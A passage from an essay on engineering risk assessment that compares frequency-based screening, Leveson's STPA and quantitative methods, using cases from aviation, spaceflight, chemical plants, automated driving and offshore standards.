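With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, an analyst who uses the median drops the scenario and one who uses the mean keeps it, although they hold the same beliefs about its frequency. Both would put the chance that the true frequency exceeds the threshold at about 29%, which a later reader would be unlikely to infer from the label "not credible".

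The mean is better for estimating total harm because the means of many scenarios can be added, unlike their medians. However, about two-thirds of this mean comes from frequencies above 10⁻⁵, which the experts gave only a 5% chance. If the analyst ruled out these frequencies and rescaled the rest of the curve, the mean would fall to about 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, just under the threshold. A verdict based on the mean would therefore depend on the shape of the curve beyond the experts' range. It seems wiser to treat the case as undecided and record the range.

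### Leveson's case against likelihood

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, objects to discarding any scenario on the basis of likelihood. An STPA team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of the people and computers that control the system, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. Next it identifies commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances and works out why a person or computer might give them. The team never estimates probabilities, so a scenario stays on the list if there is a realistic way for it to happen.

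In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson argues that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy. Engineers usually build a new system because the old ones no longer suffice, so the old failure records may not apply to it. Even if the design stays the same, people change how and where they use it. She also cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people tend to consider an event unlikely when they can't easily think of a cause. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, she suggests controlling such biases by using plausibility instead of likelihood.

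Leveson's main example is an upgraded version of the Black Hawk, a US military helicopter. The official assessment rated the loss of displayed flight information "catastrophic" but "improbable", because the aircraft had duplicate hardware and its software developers had followed a rigorous process. Leveson argues that duplicate hardware protects against parts wearing out but not against design errors, and that rigorous programming does not fix missing requirements. Her team found realistic scenarios that led to every failure the assessment had dismissed as improbable. One of these failures, a loss of external communication, had already contributed to a 1994 accident in which American F-15s shot down Black Hawks by mistake.

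She also describes a naval vessel that went into service after its owners ignored an STPA analysis. Within two months it hit a nuclear submarine, in a way that resembled one of the scenarios in the analysis.

These cases come from her own group's work, and she calls the evidence anecdotal. She doesn't say how many of the group's other scenarios have never occurred. A team that keeps nearly every scenario will usually have kept the one that later happens, so these cases are weak evidence that STPA would help a team decide what to study first.

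Leveson does suggest setting priorities by how strongly designers could control each cause. Her example ranking runs from best to worst: causes that designers can eliminate, causes they can make rarer, causes they can only detect and mitigate, and causes that only training and procedures can address. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), a thesis she supervised, builds a new matrix on the same idea, using the effectiveness of mitigation as a proxy for probability.

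Rating scenarios by how much control there is over them helps early in a design, when engineers can still change the controls but have no failure data. It works less well for dangers from outside. A petrol depot has almost no control over airliners, so an accidental crash would get the worst rating. Likelihood is the better guide in that case, because accident records show that such crashes are extremely rare.

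Leveson concedes that her ranking assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely, but she considers this a better assumption than that old failure rates will still apply. She accepts that engineers can calculate the effect of redundancy on some hardware failures. She also acknowledges that STPA cannot guarantee a complete list and does not solve every problem with risk matrices.

### Apostolakis's defence of numbers

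George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer then at MIT, defended quantification in the 2004 article *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* He wanted decisions to be "risk-informed", not "risk-based", meaning that decision-makers should consider the calculated risk alongside traditional safety requirements, such as redundancy and safety margins, and never rely on it alone.

Apostolakis thought the calculation was worth doing partly because of what analysts learn by doing it. They consider thousands of combinations of failures, far more than anyone could discuss in a workshop, and find out which contribute most to the risk. Specialists from different fields have to agree on one description of the system, which then allows outside peer review, a step he considered essential.

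Apostolakis conceded that the risk models of the time did not deal well with software failures, human errors during an accident, safety culture, or mistakes in design and manufacture. Leveson's complaints are much the same. Apostolakis would keep the calculation and rely on other requirements to cover what it leaves out. Leveson thinks that people concentrate on whatever they have data for, and she compares them to the man in the old joke who looks for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there.

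The weight of her objection depends on how an organisation uses a low risk estimate. Gaps in the calculation do limited damage if the organisation keeps its other safeguards whatever the result, but they matter a great deal if it removes a safeguard, or never studies a scenario, because the estimate is low. Screening by frequency excludes scenarios from further study because their estimated frequency is low, so Apostolakis's argument supports it less than it supports quantification in general.

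### Software, human error and new technology

The 1999 crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how a very low probability estimate can leave out a software fault. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) describes how the lander's legs unfolded as planned during the descent and the movement briefly triggered the touchdown sensors. The software interpreted this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Every part worked as specified, but the specifications did not require the software to ignore such a signal.

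Thomas describes a hypothetical safety assessment in which the software can be misled only if all three touchdown sensors fail together, with a probability of one in a billion. That figure could be correct but irrelevant, because the sensors could mislead the software without failing. He recommends a more formal version of STPA that considers both correct and misleading feedback for each unsafe command. In trials on real projects it often found unknown flaws, but he acknowledges that its extra steps and rules take longer to teach.

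Quantitative assessment can still be useful for software that fails often enough for the failures to appear in tests, but it leaves out failures that arise only in situations nobody thought to test.

Human error raises a similar problem. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, as operators restarted it after maintenance. Leveson (2026) explains in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the operators turned up the heat when it was already too high. They had no training in this start-up, expected alarms and pressure swings, and thought the reactor was warming up too slowly. An analyst could have estimated a one in 1,000 chance that they would ignore an alarm, but most people with the same instructions and instruments would probably have ignored it too.

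Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, did not react with the catalyst, so they considered a runaway reaction impossible. Earlier tests had supported this belief, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants, without an explosion.

A false belief like this can make either approach fail. An STPA team that shared it might have ruled out the reaction as confidently as a fault-tree analyst would. Leveson recommends recording such beliefs as assumptions and watching for changes that would invalidate them, such as a new catalyst. Numbers are more useful for errors in frequently repeated tasks, such as measuring out drug doses, where someone can count the mistakes.

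New technology has no failure records. When NASA wanted to compare hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions, Leveson and her colleagues asked experts how costly, difficult and effective it would be to mitigate each hazard. They combined these ratings with the severity of the hazard to produce a numerical score, which they used to rank the designs without estimating how often anything would happen.

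*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that methods designed for random hardware failures do not fit AI. Software fails because of its design, and the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf proposes that assessors first define the conditions in which a system should operate, as developers of self-driving cars do. Assessors would then go through fixed categories of users, protected characteristics, assets and points of attack, including those that do not seem risky. This protects the resulting list against an assessor's first impressions but makes it long. For a single application, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset already form 133 pairs.

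Khlaaf keeps a grid of frequency and severity for prioritizing these hazards, but treats the question of how to determine likelihood as beyond the paper's scope. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data included too few such cases. The template rates this hazard "critical" and "probable", without explaining how an assessor would arrive at "probable". The procedure is good for finding AI hazards, but assessors need another method to prioritize them.

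### Permissive screening followed by numbers

Since the two approaches fail in different ways, many teams combine them. One way is to keep every scenario with a coherent path to serious harm and then quantify those. BMW did something like this for its first car that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain that the developers list undesired behaviours of the car, design backups for each, and collect data on the uncertain parts. They then simulate the whole system to estimate the remaining risk.

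They illustrate the benefit of measuring parts separately with a car that brakes for a pedestrian only if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate their miss rates at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is then approximately

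(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1002² ≈ 0.000011.

Supporting the same figure by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, or 100 times as much data.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If dense fog made two sensors fail at once in one encounter in 10,000, the car would fail to brake about ten times as often as they calculated. Test data from 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the mistake, because there is about a 90% chance that none of them would include such fog. An engineer who asks what could make two sensors fail together may think of fog without any data.

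This procedure suits systems whose parts engineers can test separately, but it still depends on a complete list of scenarios. Leveson describes an experienced team that studied a fertiliser plant and recommended 436 actions, but missed the need to close a gas supply valve during a certain kind of shutdown. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) propose starting from the harm instead of a list of situations. They argue that a self-driving car could meet a practically infinite number of situations, and that its own decisions affect how often it meets them. A car that slows down early, for example, will rarely need to brake hard. They therefore set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from minor damage to death, and define types of incident that together cover everything that could happen.

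For example, suppose the limit for deaths is one in 100 million hours of driving. Collisions with pedestrians at under 10 km/h happen once in a million hours, and one in 1,000 of them is fatal. They use up a tenth of the limit. If one in five faster collisions is fatal, these may happen at most

0.9 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour,

or about once in 22 million hours. No incident drops out for being rare, and the total cannot creep up as it can when a team screens scenarios one at a time. But engineers still have to study causes to show that the car will stay within its limits, so much of the scenario work comes back at a later stage. The method suits road traffic because researchers have plenty of data on how collisions injure people.

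### Bounds, ranges and strength of knowledge

A full calculation is often unnecessary for screening, because the team only needs to know which side of a threshold the scenario is on. In a bounding estimate, the analyst gives every uncertain factor a deliberately pessimistic value. Suppose that a crane lifts loads over a gas pipe at most twice a year, drops at most one load in 100,000, and would rupture the pipe in at most one drop in 25. The frequency of a rupture is then at most

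2 × 0.00001 × 0.04 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

which is below a threshold of 10⁻⁶. The team can drop the scenario without knowing its true frequency. If the bound had come out at 10⁻⁴, this would not have shown that a rupture was likely, only that the team needed better figures or a safeguard. Bounding suits simple scenarios with few factors. It is unsafe when the analyst can't name a value that is surely pessimistic, and here a storm that causes several dropped loads in one day could break the bound.

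If experts can give only a range, the team can drop a scenario when the whole range lies below the threshold and the knowledge behind it is strong. It keeps the scenario when the whole range lies above the threshold, and looks for more evidence when the threshold falls within the range. The log-normal example, with its range from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, would need further study regardless of whether the analyst preferred the median or the mean. A severe scenario with a range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ but weak knowledge behind it should also stay on the list, because the range may be wrong.

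Norway's oil and gas industry revised its risk standard, NORSOK Z-013, in 2024. *Does the 2024 version of the NORSOK Z-013 standard bridge the gap* (Lorentzen-Styr, Bjørnsen and Røyksund, 2025) compares the new edition with the 2010 one. The new edition no longer uses a risk matrix to display results. When teams identify hazards, they must rate the strength of the knowledge behind their judgements of likelihood and consequences. They also have to update their hazard report throughout the facility's life, and new knowledge can lead them to reconsider a hazard they once judged negligible.

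Elsewhere, the standard lets teams save effort by using simplified methods for familiar designs. Each method has a "validity envelope", a list of conditions under which it applies. For gas explosions, the conditions include natural ventilation, limits on the size of the area, and the presence of natural gas only. A design outside the envelope needs a fuller analysis. This is a sensible way to reuse earlier work, provided the earlier designs were as safe as assumed. Lorentzen-Styr and colleagues found little scientific guidance on judging a new design by comparison with old ones. They also criticise the standard for not explaining how to interpret its probabilities.

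### Acting on severity alone

When experts cannot give even a range they would defend, a team can decide by the severity of the harm and the cost of preventing it. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. A fault could turn the steering too sharply for any driver to correct, so the manufacturer limits how hard the system can steer. The limit protects people however often the fault occurs, so nobody has to estimate its frequency.

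Drivers can usually correct a gentler drift, so the manufacturer can set a target failure rate for it, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, and check that rate in road tests. About 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough to support the target. The same product can therefore need a fixed safeguard against one fault and a measured failure rate for another.

Severity is a less useful guide when a team has many catastrophic scenarios and cannot afford to prevent them all. Leveson notes that analysts who assume the worst case when consequences are uncertain end up rating every event as severe. The team then has to compare safeguards, starting with cheap ones that would block several scenarios. For expensive safeguards that each block only one, it almost has to judge which scenario is more likely, even if experts can only rank the scenarios and not estimate their probabilities.
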